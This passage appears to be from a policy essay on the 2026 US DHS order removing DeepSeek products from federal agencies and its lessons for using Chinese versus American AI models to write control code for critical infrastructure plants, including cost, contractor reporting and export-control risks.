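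In July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, partly for reasons that depend on how a model is used. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, one reason was that prompts and answers were transferred to servers in China. That is a serious problem for an engineer who pastes a plant's control logic into DeepSeek's app, but not for one who runs the model on an isolated computer. The department also cited security flaws and harmful or inaccurate output, which could remain a problem offline. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the department's privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

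The DeepSeek order also covers contractors' tools. Contractors subject to it must make a reasonable effort to find out whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek products in their government work, and report any use they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Rules for critical infrastructure would need similar scope to deal with hidden payloads, because a ban on running Chinese models inside a plant would not cover an integrator that used one in its own office and delivered only the finished program.

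Cost, the main argument against a ban for many businesses, is a weak argument for control code. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. That matters to a company handling tens of thousands of customer requests a day, but an engineering team makes far fewer. Model fees for the AutoPLC system averaged $0.13 per programming task. Thirty times that is about $4, which is very little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

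A plant could therefore avoid Chinese models for its most sensitive control logic at little expense. The ban would do more harm if it pushed the plant from an open model to a closed cloud service that it could neither inspect nor freeze. An American open-weight model would avoid this problem, and Rockwell has already demonstrated one from NVIDIA that writes PLC code offline. Uren considers American open models generally worse than Chinese ones, but that ranking may not hold for Structured Text, especially after fine-tuning. The chairmen also recommend public support for American open-weight models. In a July letter released by the House Homeland Security Committee, they acknowledged that companies had practical reasons to choose Chinese models and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in high-risk uses.

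Relying on future Chinese models also carries a commercial risk. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies that would cover some models deployed abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A plant that had already downloaded a model could keep running it, but might not be able to get the next version or a fix for a fault.
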